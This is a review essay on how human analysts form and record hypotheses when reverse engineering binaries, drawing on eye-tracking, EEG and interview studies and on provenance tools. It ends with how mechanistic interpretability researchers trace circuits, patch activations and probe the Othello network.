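Δ is the total distance, in lines, between each method (Java's word for a function) and the place that calls it. Λ̄ is the average length of a method. For example, one program had two methods, 7 and 4 lines long, so Λ̄ was 5.5. Line 11 called a method that began on line 2, so Δ was 9 and i was 9/5.5, or 1.64. Readers who follow a program's execution have to jump further when its score is higher.

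More experienced participants read less linearly, but the program's layout affected reading order more than experience did. When analysts read binaries, the disassembler sets the layout, so some of what looks like an analyst's strategy may come from the tool. Mantovani and colleagues found that nearly everyone moved to the closer of two blocks, which is consistent with this.

Differences in gaze don't always come with differences in understanding. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026), a paper on how people read code while a language model is writing it, cites a study in which coloured backgrounds changed where novices looked but did not significantly affect their understanding of the code. In another study, experts judging whether code was trustworthy made more fixations than novices but understood it no better.

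### Tracing a secret through nine lines of code

The most detailed eye-tracking experiment on reverse engineering tested whether analysts reason better when they can see the partial results of automated analysis. Matzen, Leger and Reedy (2021) ran it with 20 employees of Sandia National Laboratories and reported it in *Effects of Precise and Imprecise Value-Set Analysis (VSA) Information*. Value-set analysis is an automated method that lists the values each register or memory location may hold at a given point in a program. Many tools compute these lists as an intermediate step and then discard them.

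Participants saw 24 short C snippets that resembled decompiler output. Each snippet moved values marked PUBLIC or SENSITIVE through memory and printed one of them. Participants had to say whether the snippet would always, sometimes or never print the sensitive value. Analysts face the same kind of question when they check whether a program can leak a password.

Here is one of the problems, with shorter variable names and added comments. `alloc()` reserves a block of memory and returns its address. `*a` is the value stored at the address in `a`.

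```
a = alloc()       // a holds the address of block 1
*a = SENSITIVE    // block 1 now holds the secret
b = a             // b also holds the address of block 1
a = alloc()       // a now holds the address of block 2
*a = PUBLIC       // block 2 holds harmless data
c = alloc()       // c holds the address of block 3
*c = b            // block 3 holds the address of block 1
d = *c            // d holds the address of block 1
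print(*d)         // prints block 1: SENSITIVE
```

The answer is "always". The variable `a` changes meaning halfway through, so a reader who forgets that `b` kept the old address may think the code prints the harmless data.

For a third of the problems, participants saw only the code. For another third they also saw a precise list of possible values, and for the rest an imprecise list. The researchers wrote the lists by hand. Apart from the line for `a`, they looked like this:

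| Location | Precise list | Imprecise list |
|---|---|---|
| `b` | address of block 1 | address of block 1 or 2 |
| `c` | address of block 3 | address of block 3 |
| `d` | address of block 1 | address of block 1 or 2 |
| Block 1 | SENSITIVE | PUBLIC or SENSITIVE |
| Block 2 | PUBLIC | PUBLIC or SENSITIVE |
| Block 3 | address of block 1 | address of block 1 or 2 |

An analysis that ignores the order of the lines would produce the imprecise list. It would record only that `a` holds the address of block 1 at some point and of block 2 at another, so it would have to assume that either write through `a` could go to either block. Tool builders accept this kind of imprecision because it lets an analysis handle large programs.

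With the precise list, a participant can answer in two steps, by seeing that `d` leads to block 1 and that block 1 holds the secret. A participant can never determine the answer from the imprecise list, because it always includes both values for the printed location, even when only one is possible. But both lists always include the true value, so an analyst can trust that a value missing from either list is impossible.

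### Did the imprecise lists really help?

Precise lists made participants faster and more accurate, by large and clear margins. Without a list, participants got the harder problems wrong 40% of the time. With a precise list, they did about equally well on easy and hard problems.

Matzen and colleagues had predicted that people would do no better with the imprecise lists than with no list, and perhaps worse. People did take longer, but they were also more accurate. The researchers think the extra time probably explains the extra accuracy, since people who work more slowly often make fewer mistakes.

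The evidence for this gain is thin. The researchers compared each participant's accuracy with the imprecise lists and with no list, and got a p-value of 0.04 (t = 1.79, 20 participants). But they used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in one direction. Researchers can justify such a test when they predicted that direction in advance, but here they had predicted that accuracy would stay the same or fall. An ordinary two-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.09, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

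The slowdown was also borderline (t = 2.01), although the researchers had at least expected people who tried to use the imprecise lists to be slower. They also ran many other comparisons on the same data, so a few borderline results were likely to occur by chance.

Without a list, people were significantly less accurate on hard problems than on easy ones. With the imprecise lists this gap disappeared, which is further evidence for the gain. The lists may therefore have helped mainly on hard problems. Across participants, each problem appeared equally often with each type of list, so the gain can't have come from pairing the lists with easier problems.

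Even if the gain is real, it may have come from the lists naming every block of memory, which could have made the addresses easier to track, rather than from extra time. To separate these explanations, researchers could give one group a list of names without values, or make people without a list spend as long on each problem as people with one.

The answers also don't show how sure participants were. Of the 69 wrong answers to questions whose correct answer was "always" or "never", 58 were "sometimes". Matzen and colleagues suspect that people clicked "sometimes" when they didn't know, and recommend adding a separate "unsure" button. In the imprecise condition, someone who believed the list would also have answered "sometimes".

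The researchers draw cautious advice for tool builders from these results. When time is short, a slower but fully precise analysis may be worth waiting for if accuracy matters, but if accuracy matters less, showing nothing may be better than showing imprecise results. They had also noticed that reverse engineers often avoid imprecise analyses when they can do the work by hand, which would make sense if reading the results takes more time than it saves.

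The experiment tested the effect of imprecise results but not of false ones. A list that includes too much leaves the analyst with work to do, whereas an invented flaw can send them after something that isn't there. The analysts whom Votipka and colleagues interviewed used decompilers knowing that the output was sometimes wrong, and some participants in the study by Basque and colleagues believed in flaws that a language model had invented. The gain in accuracy, if it exists, may not carry over to tools that produce false results.

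### Where people looked

A technical problem spoiled the eye data from five participants, leaving eight with considerable relevant experience and seven with less. These participants used both kinds of list, with an average of about 37% of fixations on the precise lists and 18% on the imprecise ones.

The order in which people looked is more interesting. Someone who starts at the top has to follow every value through the code, including the ones that don't matter. Someone who starts at the `print` line knows which location to ask about and can work backwards from there. This is how many people looked at the `print` line before the top of the code, judging by their average times:

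| List shown | More experienced (of 8) | Less experienced (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| Imprecise | 6 | 1 |
| Precise | 5 | 2 |

Matzen and colleagues conclude that precise lists led several of the less experienced people to adopt the experts' strategy. But only two of them read the code in the experts' order with precise lists, compared with one with imprecise lists. The evidence is stronger that precise lists changed where people began. When the list was precise, 11 of the 15 participants looked at it first, including five of the less experienced. On one problem, a participant looked at the list, then the `print` line, then the list again, and clicked the answer without reading anything else.

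The lists also seemed to close the gap in accuracy between the two groups. The more experienced participants did better without a list, though the difference was only just significant, and there was no significant difference with either kind of list. But the groups had only 11 and 9 members, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Mantovani and colleagues found no significant difference in solution time between people who worked backwards and those who worked forwards. The Sandia problems may favour working backwards more, because each one is about a single printed value.

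Gaze data alone can't establish why someone looked at a line. On some of the problems, participants with a precise list looked relatively more often at the lines near the end of the calculation, where the code determines which location receives a value. Matzen and colleagues interpret this as people checking their reading of the list against the code. If so, they were testing a conclusion they already held. But a participant who hadn't understood the list and was working out the answer from the code might look at the same lines.

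### Do meaningful variable names help?

*Using Eye-Tracking to Quantify Reverse Engineering Expertise* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2023) reports three further studies at Sandia. The researchers varied the variable names and the complexity of the code, and gave people tasks such as identifying a function or finding a bug. Some participants read freely, some saw one line at a time, and some read through a moving window that showed only the code around the point where their eyes rested. The window resembles Mantovani and colleagues' restricted focus viewer, except that people moved it with their eyes instead of a mouse. Meaningful variable names clearly helped, and expertise affected both how people looked over the code as a whole and how they looked at particular lines.

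The 2021 experiment had found no benefit from using words as variable names. Participants got 81.2% right on the half of the problems that used words and 81.4% on the half that used less meaningful names like `eax`, the name of a register.

The two results probably differ because the tasks did. A reader can trace a value through nine lines without knowing what the program is for, and the words in the 2021 problems gave no clue to its purpose anyway. The names in the problem above, `note`, `sams`, `katies` and `delivery`, suggest a story about passing on a message but don't indicate which block holds the secret. A name like `checksum` is much more useful to someone trying to identify a function. When Nguyen and colleagues asked students to predict the output of short functions, which also depended on tracing values, the students also lost less than two percentage points when the names were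 meaningless.

The 2021 comparison was also secondary to the experiment's main purpose. Matzen and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't spread the two kinds of name evenly across the four types of problem, some of which were much harder than others. If the harder types had more of the meaningful names, this would have hidden a benefit from using them.

Peitek and colleagues also compared code with meaningful names to code with obfuscated ones, because earlier research suggested that readers without meaningful names have to build up their understanding line by line. Obfuscating the names had only a minor effect on the order in which people read the code. Names may help people form a guess about the code without much changing their reading order, in which case eye tracking would be a poor way to measure how much names help.

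### Combining gaze with speech

In *I see an IC*, Walendy, Becker and colleagues (2024) recorded the gaze and speech of 41 people at a university as they solved puzzles that imitate the reverse engineering of computer chips. They recorded speech as well as gaze because it can show why people look where they do. Each puzzle shows a small circuit of logic gates, which combine signals by rules such as AND, OR and NOT. The participant has to set three switches so that a light bulb comes on and a danger sign stays off.

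Twenty participants talked while they worked. The other 21 worked in silence and then talked through a replay of their session that showed their eye movements. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in solution time or number of attempts, although a small effect could go unnoticed in groups of this size. Talking might still affect longer and harder work, and Pennington had found that it changed the results of programmers reading source code.

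Eye tracking revealed things that people got wrong or left out when they talked. While watching the replay of the first puzzle, one participant began to explain that they had looked at the bulb and the danger sign near the start, then said, "based on where my eyes were, that's not true." They had probably developed that habit in later puzzles and remembered always having it. An interviewer without the recording would have had no reason to doubt the first version. Hindsight may have introduced the same kind of error into the interviews by Votipka and colleagues.

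An eye tracker keeps recording when people stop talking, and people who talked as they worked also spoke less when the work got harder. They said about 72 words a minute in a puzzle with a disguised gate, which looked like one type but behaved like another, compared with 96 in ordinary puzzles.

The researchers could tell from people's speech whether they were following a signal forward from the switches or backward from the bulb, which is hard to tell from a series of fixations. But they often couldn't tell from speech which gate a person meant, even with a screen recording. When they matched the speech and eye-tracking records by time, backward tracing mostly appeared near the outputs and forward tracing near the switches.

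In one puzzle, participants could work out all three switches by tracing back from the bulb and ignoring the danger sign. Walendy and colleagues grouped participants by where they said they had started, using the video for those who hadn't said, and compared the groups' gaze over the first 20 seconds.

| Where they started | Average time on each part of the bulb's path | Average time on each other part |
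|---|---|---|
| Bulb | 1.44 seconds | 0.52 seconds |
| Danger sign | 0.99 seconds | 0.65 seconds |

The researchers argue that the two strategies leave distinctive gaze patterns, and that software could learn to detect a strategy from gaze in larger groups. The averages do differ, but even people who started at the danger sign spent longer looking at each part of the bulb's path. A simple rule that people start where they look most would have classified both groups as starting at the bulb.

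The puzzles also show that a long look can be misleading. One puzzle had an ink blot in place of a gate, and one participant spent most of their fixations on it, although the puzzle could be solved without knowing what was under it. The participant may have believed that the hidden gate was the key to the circuit, or may have been staring at the odd one out.

### Reading judgements from the brain

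Marsh, Rego and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Internal Decision Making During Reverse Engineering Tasks*, tried to detect analysts' judgements without asking for them. As nine reverse engineers used Ghidra to look for vulnerabilities, they recorded the participants' brain activity with scalp electrodes, their gaze and pupil size with an eye tracker, and their clicks and scrolling. The participants solved 39% of the problems on average.

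The researchers looked for the P300, a bump in the brain's electrical activity about 300 milliseconds after a person notices something rare or important. Before the main task, each participant listened for occasional high tones among low ones, which reliably produces the signal. They trained a small neural network on each person's recordings to tell these moments from quiet rest, and it was right about 96% of the time. They then ran it on the recordings made while participants worked in Ghidra, where it detected about seven such moments a minute.

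A moment of recognition could mean "this matters" or "this doesn't", so they split the detections by a measure of mental engagement:

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

The three terms are the strengths of brain waves in three frequency ranges. About 16% of the detections came with high engagement. Marsh and colleagues interpret these as moments when the analyst found something relevant, and the others as moments when the analyst dismissed some code. Two other measurements fit this interpretation. The analysts' pupils were wider and steadier at the high-engagement moments, and those moments came more often just before a click followed by scrolling, which the researchers take as a sign that the analyst was following up a possible flaw.

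Clicks and scrolling provide only weak support. Just 2.84% of the high-engagement moments came within two seconds before this sequence, compared with 0.22% of the others. The difference is statistically significant, but if the interpretation is right, analysts hardly ever followed up a promising find in this way. The 96% figure is for telling tones from rest, and nobody has shown that the network can pick out moments of recognition as well from the constant activity of reading code. Marsh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent record of what the analysts were judging at any moment. They chose not to have analysts press a button because this would have distracted them and disturbed the signal.

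They propose a tool that would use the analyst's brain activity to highlight code the analyst had found interesting and grey out code the analyst had dismissed. The recommender program in *CAVA*, a paper on helping novice reverse engineers, also relies on physiological sensors. Greying out code seems riskier than highlighting it. The participants failed on about six problems in ten, so some of the code they dismissed was probably important. Greying it out would make a wrong first judgement harder to revise.

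## How do analysts record beliefs they are not yet sure of?

Analysts often record a conclusion in the disassembler by replacing a meaningless label with a name for what they think the function or variable does. Of the 16 analysts whom Votipka and colleagues interviewed, 14 renamed variables, 14 took notes, and 8 reconstructed data structures, which means working out how a program lays out related values in memory. An analyst can rename a function after a glance, so a new name may not amount to what Brooks called binding a hypothesis to code.

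### Why analysts write things down

One malware analyst kept seeing calls to the address 40F880 and could not tell what they were for. He worked out what the code there did and renamed it "read file", and from then on every line that called it made sense to him.

Other notes help analysts with their own reasoning. A vulnerability hunter said he can usually hold about two operations in his head and writes down anything longer. If a program adds 7 to a number x, doubles the result and subtracts 14, an analyst who writes 2 × (x + 7) − 14 can see that the program only doubles x. This is easy to miss when reading the three instructions one by one.

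Another participant writes out the conditions that must hold for the program to reach a piece of code that may be ten functions deep. When there are too many to handle by hand, she gives them to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy them all.

### Do people who annotate more do better?

Mantovani and colleagues counted the comments and new names that people added while working on the two small programs described earlier.

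| Average number of | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 24 | 11 |
| Renamed variables | 19 | 7 |
| Renamed functions | 12 | 2 |

None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4). Because the researchers had defined the groups largely by speed, this means they found no reliable link between annotating and solving the exercises quickly. They had expected one, and suspect it would appear in larger, more complicated programs, perhaps with several analysts working together. This is plausible, since the two programs had only 20 functions in total and a quick analyst could remember what most of them did.

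The result is also weaker evidence against a link than it looks. The averages of 12 and 2 didn't differ significantly, so people within the groups must have varied a great deal, and a few of them probably did most of the renaming. The experts finished in about a quarter of the time, so they annotated at roughly ten times the novices' rate. The researchers compared only the totals, and their log couldn't include notes on paper.

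The counts also don't show whether the names were right. In the study by Basque and colleagues, about a third of the names people gave to functions were wrong.

### How one wrong name spreads

When an analyst renames a function, the disassembler displays the new name everywhere the program calls it. If the name was a guess, anyone who reads those calls later, including the analyst, sees no sign of that.

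Suppose a function called `sub_401200` goes through some data byte by byte and reduces it to a single number. An analyst skims it, notices bit shifts, which are common in cryptography, and renames it `hash_password`. Two other functions call it, and a decompiler now shows them roughly like this:

```
sub_401300(data, size):
    n = hash_password(data, size)
    if n equals the stored number: return 1
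    return 0

sub_401400(data, size):
    n = hash_password(data, size)
    write data to a file
    write n to the same file
```

The analyst concludes that the first function checks a password at login, and names it `check_login`. The second appears to save a password to a file without protecting it, so the analyst names it `save_password`, adds the comment "password stored unencrypted" and lists this as a security flaw in a draft report. Both conclusions are reasonable if the name `hash_password` is correct.

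The next day, the analyst notices the constant EDB88320 in `sub_401200`. This constant belongs to CRC-32, a common checksum, which is a number that programs use to detect accidental damage to data. The analyst renames the function `crc32`, and the disassembler corrects both calls. Everything the analyst inferred from the old name stays as it was:

| What the analyst recorded | Does the disassembler correct it? | What the analyst has to reconsider |
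|---|---|---|
| `hash_password`, in both calls | Yes | Nothing |
| `check_login` | No | What data this function checks, which could be a settings file or a network message |
| `save_password` | No | What data this function saves |
| "Password stored unencrypted" | No | Whether anything else suggests that the data is a password |
| The flaw in the draft report | No | Whether to delete it |
| Names of functions that call `check_login` | No | Whether they depended on that name |

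Cross-references lead from `crc32` to the two callers, but they don't show why the analyst chose the name `check_login`. If the analyst had also seen the text "Wrong password" nearby, the name could still be right. Without a record of the reasons, the analyst has to reread the function to find out.

Votipka and colleagues recommend that tools learn from analysts' annotations and apply them to similar code. This would save work when an annotation is right, but in this case it might have spread the word "password" to functions the analyst had never opened. A wrong name suggested by a language model can spread in the same way.

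### Why analysts lose track of their reasons

The provenance of a conclusion is the record of how someone reached it. Henry and Peterson (2020) report in *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* that the experienced reverse engineers they interviewed had trouble managing hypotheses, organising results and reporting findings.

Henry's (2020) dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Analytic Provenance for Software Reverse Engineers*, gives a fuller account of what appear to be the same interviews. Henry recruited the five participants through contacts at national security organisations. Two were malware analysts, two analysed cyber tools and one analysed software, and they had between 4 and 13 years' experience. Each interview lasted about two hours.

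The participants wrote down just enough to resume a task later and rarely recorded dead ends. One said that "8 out of 10 are dead ends" and that he had no way of telling colleagues where he had already looked without success. On large projects these analysts usually worked in teams of two to five, so a colleague could easily repeat the same search.

They kept most of the notes they did take separate from the code. They copied images and text from the disassembler into PowerPoint or OneNote and kept other notes in plain text files. A single file became hard to search, and several files were hard to combine into a report. Another participant said that if he read a colleague's notes, only two or three things would probably make sense, and he would still have to go through the code himself.

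Final reports had a similar problem. Participants filled them with screenshots and diagrams as evidence, but a screenshot shows only what was on the screen at one moment. In the example above, a screenshot of `sub_401400` taken on the first day would look like proof that the program stores passwords unprotected. A reader could not tell that the analyst had made up the word "password".

The length of some projects probably makes this worse. One participant said that a complex program can take from six months to several years, long enough for an analyst to forget why they chose a name. Analysts also become less systematic under time pressure. The participant who described the dead ends said that he collects all the details only when he has plenty of time, and that he often works on several projects at once.

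Henry interviewed only five people, all from similar organisations, so his findings may not hold for analysts in general. Security rules kept him from watching them work and from recording three of the interviews, though he checked his findings with the participants afterwards. His project was also based on the idea that tools for recording provenance might help reverse engineers, which may have drawn attention to problems that such tools could solve. Still, the complaints are consistent with the study by Votipka and colleagues, whose participants preferred tools tied to the code.

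### Keeping the history automatically

Henry then built SensorRE, an add-on for the disassembler Binary Ninja. It saves changes such as new names, comments and highlights as points in a tree, which the analyst sees in a web browser. Clicking a point returns the disassembler to its state at that moment. If the analyst goes back and tries a different idea, the tree gains a new branch and keeps the old one.

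In a scenario that Henry wrote to demonstrate the tool, an analyst looks for the password in a practice program. The analyst guesses that a function's second argument is the password and renames it to match, but later realises that it is the password's size. The password turns out to be the third argument. Correcting the name starts a new branch, so the wrong guess stays on record without the analyst having to write anything extra.

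The tree shows the order of the analyst's actions but not the reasons for them. In the checksum example, it would show that `check_login` came after `hash_password`, so the analyst would know which names to suspect, but not which of them depended on the mistake. Going back to the point before the mistake would undo all later work, including the parts that were right.

Henry tested SensorRE with four experts and 11 graduate students. The students answered questions about a practice program of about 750 functions. To help them, they received a history of about 15 steps from an imaginary colleague who had partly analysed the program. Seven students got every question right, two got half right and two got none right. The two who got none right were among the three who began by searching the program in Binary Ninja. The other eight started with the colleague's history.

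This is only weak evidence that the history helped. The students chose where to begin, and the weaker ones may have been less likely to think of the history. Henry had no comparison group working without SensorRE. He also measured only accuracy, speed and the number of queries, which don't show whether a student would notice a wrong guess in a colleague's work.

One expert wanted to be able to delete steps from the tree because he often reconsiders earlier hypotheses and didn't want a cluttered display. Hiding the steps instead would keep the display clear without again losing the record of dead ends.

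### Question marks, comments and bookmarks

The analyst in Henry's scenario also marks some guesses as uncertain. Early on, the analyst suspects that a function handles the user's input, adds the comment "input fxn?" and gives the function a name ending in a question mark. After finding the real setup function, the analyst removes the comment and the name. Henry invented the scenario, so it illustrates one way to mark doubt but can't show how common it is.

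A word that marks doubt in a name is useful because it appears wherever the name does. If the analyst in the checksum example had chosen `maybe_hash_password`, both callers would have displayed the word "maybe". The analyst might still have named the second function `save_password`, but would have been reminded to check before reporting a flaw. The doubt would still be lost at the next step unless the analyst also put "maybe" in the names of the two callers.

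An ordinary comment appears only where the analyst put it, so someone reading `sub_401400` wouldn't see a comment expressing doubt inside `sub_401200`. But a comment can explain the analyst's reasoning. If the analyst had written "named for its call to hash_password" beside `check_login`, a text search for the old name, `hash_password`, would have found that comment after the correction.

Disassemblers also let analysts bookmark an address, which marks a place to return to without claiming anything about the code there. Similarly, one of Henry's participants writes down the address where he saw something interesting, in case he wants to follow it up. Recording an address is a safer way to note a vague suspicion than naming the code, because nobody will mistake an address for a finding.

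We lack good evidence about how often analysts use any of these methods. Mantovani and colleagues report how many names people added but not what the names were, so it's unclear how many of the names expressed doubt. Teams may also lack a shared convention. Allison Wong interviewed experts about working in teams for a 2022 thesis that Henry supervised, and noted that researchers had identified common practices for developing software together but had not explored similar standards for reverse engineering.

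### What Ghidra and IDA record about a name

Ghidra and IDA both keep track of where a name came from. Ghidra's *Enum SourceType*, a page of documentation for people who write extensions, lists four possible sources:

| Source | Where the name came from |
|---|---|
| `DEFAULT` | Ghidra's own placeholder |
| `ANALYSIS` | Automatic analysis |
| `IMPORTED` | Information that Ghidra imported |
| `USER_DEFINED` | The user |

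None of these values indicates how sure anyone was. In the checksum example, Ghidra would store `hash_password`, `check_login` and `crc32` all as names from the user, although the first was a guess, the second depended on that guess, and the third was based on a distinctive constant.

IDA's categories are slightly different. Its maker, Hex-Rays, separates automatically generated names that mean something from "dummy" names that don't, such as `loc_401163` in the PIN example. Dummy names never appear in IDA's list of names. Extensions can check whether a name came from the user or from automatic analysis. According to Hex-Rays' *IDA C++ SDK 9.2*, this check depends partly on a flag for names that are "autogenerated but meaningful".

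An extension can also set this flag. Hex-Rays documents a command that assigns a name and can mark it as automatic or not. Depending on how it was written, an extension could therefore insert a name suggested by a language model and leave it looking like the analyst's own.

Ghidra also ranks its sources by priority. According to a Ghidra guide hosted on Mintlify, which may not come from Ghidra's developers, names from users rank highest and automatic analysis won't overwrite them.

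This rule is sensible when the analyst is right, because it stops an automatic process from erasing days of work, but it protects guesses just as firmly. If the analyst had renamed `sub_401200` to `hash_password` and an automatic analysis had later recognised the checksum, the wrong name would have stayed. If analysts could mark a name as tentative, they could use it while reading, and the tool could still replace it when better evidence turned up.

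## How do interpretability researchers form and test hypotheses about neural networks?

Researchers who study neural networks also name parts whose purpose they have had to guess. A neural network, such as a language model, is a long chain of calculations whose results depend on many numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers automatically, so no programmer decided what each one is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what they do.

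### Why researchers compare a network to a binary

Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), likens this work to reverse engineering a compiled program and matches up the parts:

| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters |
| Processor that runs the binary | Architecture (the fixed plan of the calculations) |
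| Memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature |

A network's parameters stay the same for every input, like a program's instructions. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, like the contents of a program's memory during a run.

Nobody could understand a program or a neural network by trying every input. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. Reverse engineers avoid this problem by reading the code, which is a finite description of everything the program can do. Olah hopes that researchers can learn to read a network's parameters in the same way.

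To understand a neural network's parameters, researchers need to know what its activations stand for. A parameter only describes how one activation affects another, just as the statement `y = x + 5` means little to someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` are. An analyst has to divide a program's memory into variables and work out what each one holds, and a researcher has to do the same with a network's activations, dividing them into features, such as one that responds to curves in an image. Olah calls this arguably the central task of the field, and expects reverse engineering a network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

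Programs usually store one thing in each byte of memory, and networks sometimes store one feature in each neuron, a single unit of the network. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), one likely reason is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers then have to search for the particular weighted mixture of neurons that makes up a feature, which they call a direction. A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a calculation.

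Olah admits that "feature" is hard to define. Limiting features to properties that people can describe would exclude any that people don't understand. If any function of the input counts, a "car and cat detector" is as good a feature as a "car detector", even though it looks like an arbitrary mixture. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's activations divide. This fits his intuition about cars and cats, but it doesn't include a way to check that a unit is independent.

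### Studies of researchers at work

There seems to be no published interview study of people who reverse engineer neural networks. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) describes one that was recruiting in late 2025. Interpretability researchers and people in other fields are interviewed for 15 to 30 minutes about their projects and "pain points". That is enough time to list frustrations, but hardly enough to go through the reasoning behind a whole project.

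The closest published study is probably *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), which reports interviews with 18 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical difficulties, including formulating the problem. They used interpretability methods to check models for their employer, not to reverse engineer a network.

Some members of the Northeastern team have watched beginners. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens, a method that shows which word a language model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear inside the model and gave it the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer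 predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

Of the ten students who finished, nine found something potentially interesting like this but struggled to turn it into a general claim. The student with the pilot prompt was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Another generated more variants of a prompt than they could read. Several asked for a way to change the model's internal state, because the logit lens shows only what information is present at a layer, and later layers may overwrite it. None of the students had a background in machine-learning research, but they had seen for themselves that they needed to test what they found.

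Lincroft and colleagues point out that most evidence on how people read interpretability results concerns older methods, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly influenced a prediction. Users tend to overtrust these methods. The main evidence on mechanistic work is researchers' accounts of their own practice, which are written in hindsight and probably make the process look neater than it was.

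### From exploring to testing

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, divides a project into four stages in *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025). A researcher chooses a problem (ideation), gathers information about it (exploration), tests specific hypotheses (understanding) and turns the results into a few well-supported claims (distillation).

During exploration, researchers have no hypothesis to test. They might start from a question such as "What changes in a language model when a company trains it to chat?", run many quick experiments and plot the results in different ways. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck at this point because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and a clear next step. He suggests regularly asking whether the work is producing enough information for the time spent, and keeping a document of the most interesting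 results.

The understanding stage begins when the researcher can write down a hypothesis and has some idea of what evidence would show it to be true or false. One of Nanda's example hypotheses is that chat models store a summary of the user's request in the marker at the end of the user's message. He looks for experiments by imagining that the hypothesis is true and working out what else would follow. The best experiments distinguish between several plausible hypotheses, though he says few experiments do this in practice. Researchers often go back to exploring for a while after odd results, and they often find that experiments are missing when they write up the work.

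Nanda has supervised more than 20 papers, but this is advice about how he thinks projects should go. *Circuit Tracing* shows the steps more concretely because it follows one example from start to finish.

### Tracing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues wanted to know how an 18-layer language model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

To get features, the researchers first trained a second network to imitate part of the model, using units of which only about a hundred are active at each token. Researchers generally work out what such a feature represents by reading examples of text on which it is active, and then label it. Tools such as *ConceptViz* (2025) also let them quickly check the label by typing in their own text and seeing which words activate the feature.

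Next they traced the connections. For a given prompt, the influence of one feature on another is

A = a × w

where a is how active the earlier feature is and w is the weight of the connection between them. If the feature for "Digital" has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.5, it adds 1 to a later feature. The contributions add up, and the later feature becomes active if the total passes its threshold. The method therefore shows exactly how much each earlier feature contributed.

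Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues keep those that contribute most to the output, which typically removes about nine-tenths of the features but cuts the explained share of the behaviour by only 20%. That still leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group similar features under a common label.

The simplified diagram for the acronym has three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for saying that word's first letter, and these lead to a group of features labelled "say DAG". Other features represent being inside an acronym. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers guess that it mainly affects which parts of the prompt the model attends to, and their method doesn't explain attention.

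At this point the researchers have only a hypothesis about the model, because the imitation network may reach the same answer by a different route. Its most likely next token matched the model's for only about half of a set of test prompts. The researchers add corrections that make the two agree exactly on the prompt under study, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the mechanisms are the same. To test the hypothesis, they change the strength of a feature in the real model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They report that the results generally agreed with the predictions in direction and pattern, with some deviations.

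### How an intervention works

Interventions are much easier in a network than in a living brain, because researchers can read and change every activation. A common kind is activation patching, which Lincroft and colleagues explain with two famous buildings:

| Run | Prompt | What the researcher changes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | "The Eiffel Tower is in" | Nothing | Paris |
| Target | "The Colosseum is in" | Nothing | Rome |
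| Patched | "The Colosseum is in" | Replaces one activation with its value from the source run | Paris or Rome |

If the patched run produces "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If it still produces "Rome", the information was elsewhere. Researchers normally repeat this over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts, since one success could be peculiar to one pair. Even then, the result shows where the information is but not what it means. The activation might represent "Paris", "France" or the Eiffel Tower, and all three would push the answer toward "Paris". To distinguish them, the researcher could ask about the country instead.

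Researchers can use the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* to trace, label and intervene. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the tool's graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Other libraries cover different parts of the work, and *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers may have to convert one library's output before using it in another.

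Researchers are also handing over some of the steps to language models. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way to automate feature labelling, which is slow to do by hand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that works in a loop modelled on a human researcher's. In each round it analyses the last results, states three to five hypotheses to explain them, and proposes the next experiments with a reason for each. Few people write down that many hypotheses every time. But the agent decides when to stop, so it can still settle on a wrong answer too early.

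### The Othello network

In 2023, researchers corrected an earlier conclusion about a network trained on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs. To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the earlier study used probes, small classifiers that try to read a property from a network's activations. Linear probes, which use only a weighted sum of the activations, were poor at telling black discs from white ones, but more complicated probes succeeded. This suggested that the network represented the board in a nonlinear form.

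Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the earlier researchers had looked for the wrong property. A linear probe works well if it is trained to detect "my colour" and "opponent's colour" instead of black and white.

| Whose turn | Disc on the square | What the network represents |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine |
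| Black | White | Opponent's |
| White | Black | Opponent's |
| White | White | Mine |

A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "opponent's" on white's. If m is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "opponent's", and p is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, then m × p is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. No weighted sum of m and p gives the right colour in all four cases, so a linear probe for colour fails even though the network's representation is simple.

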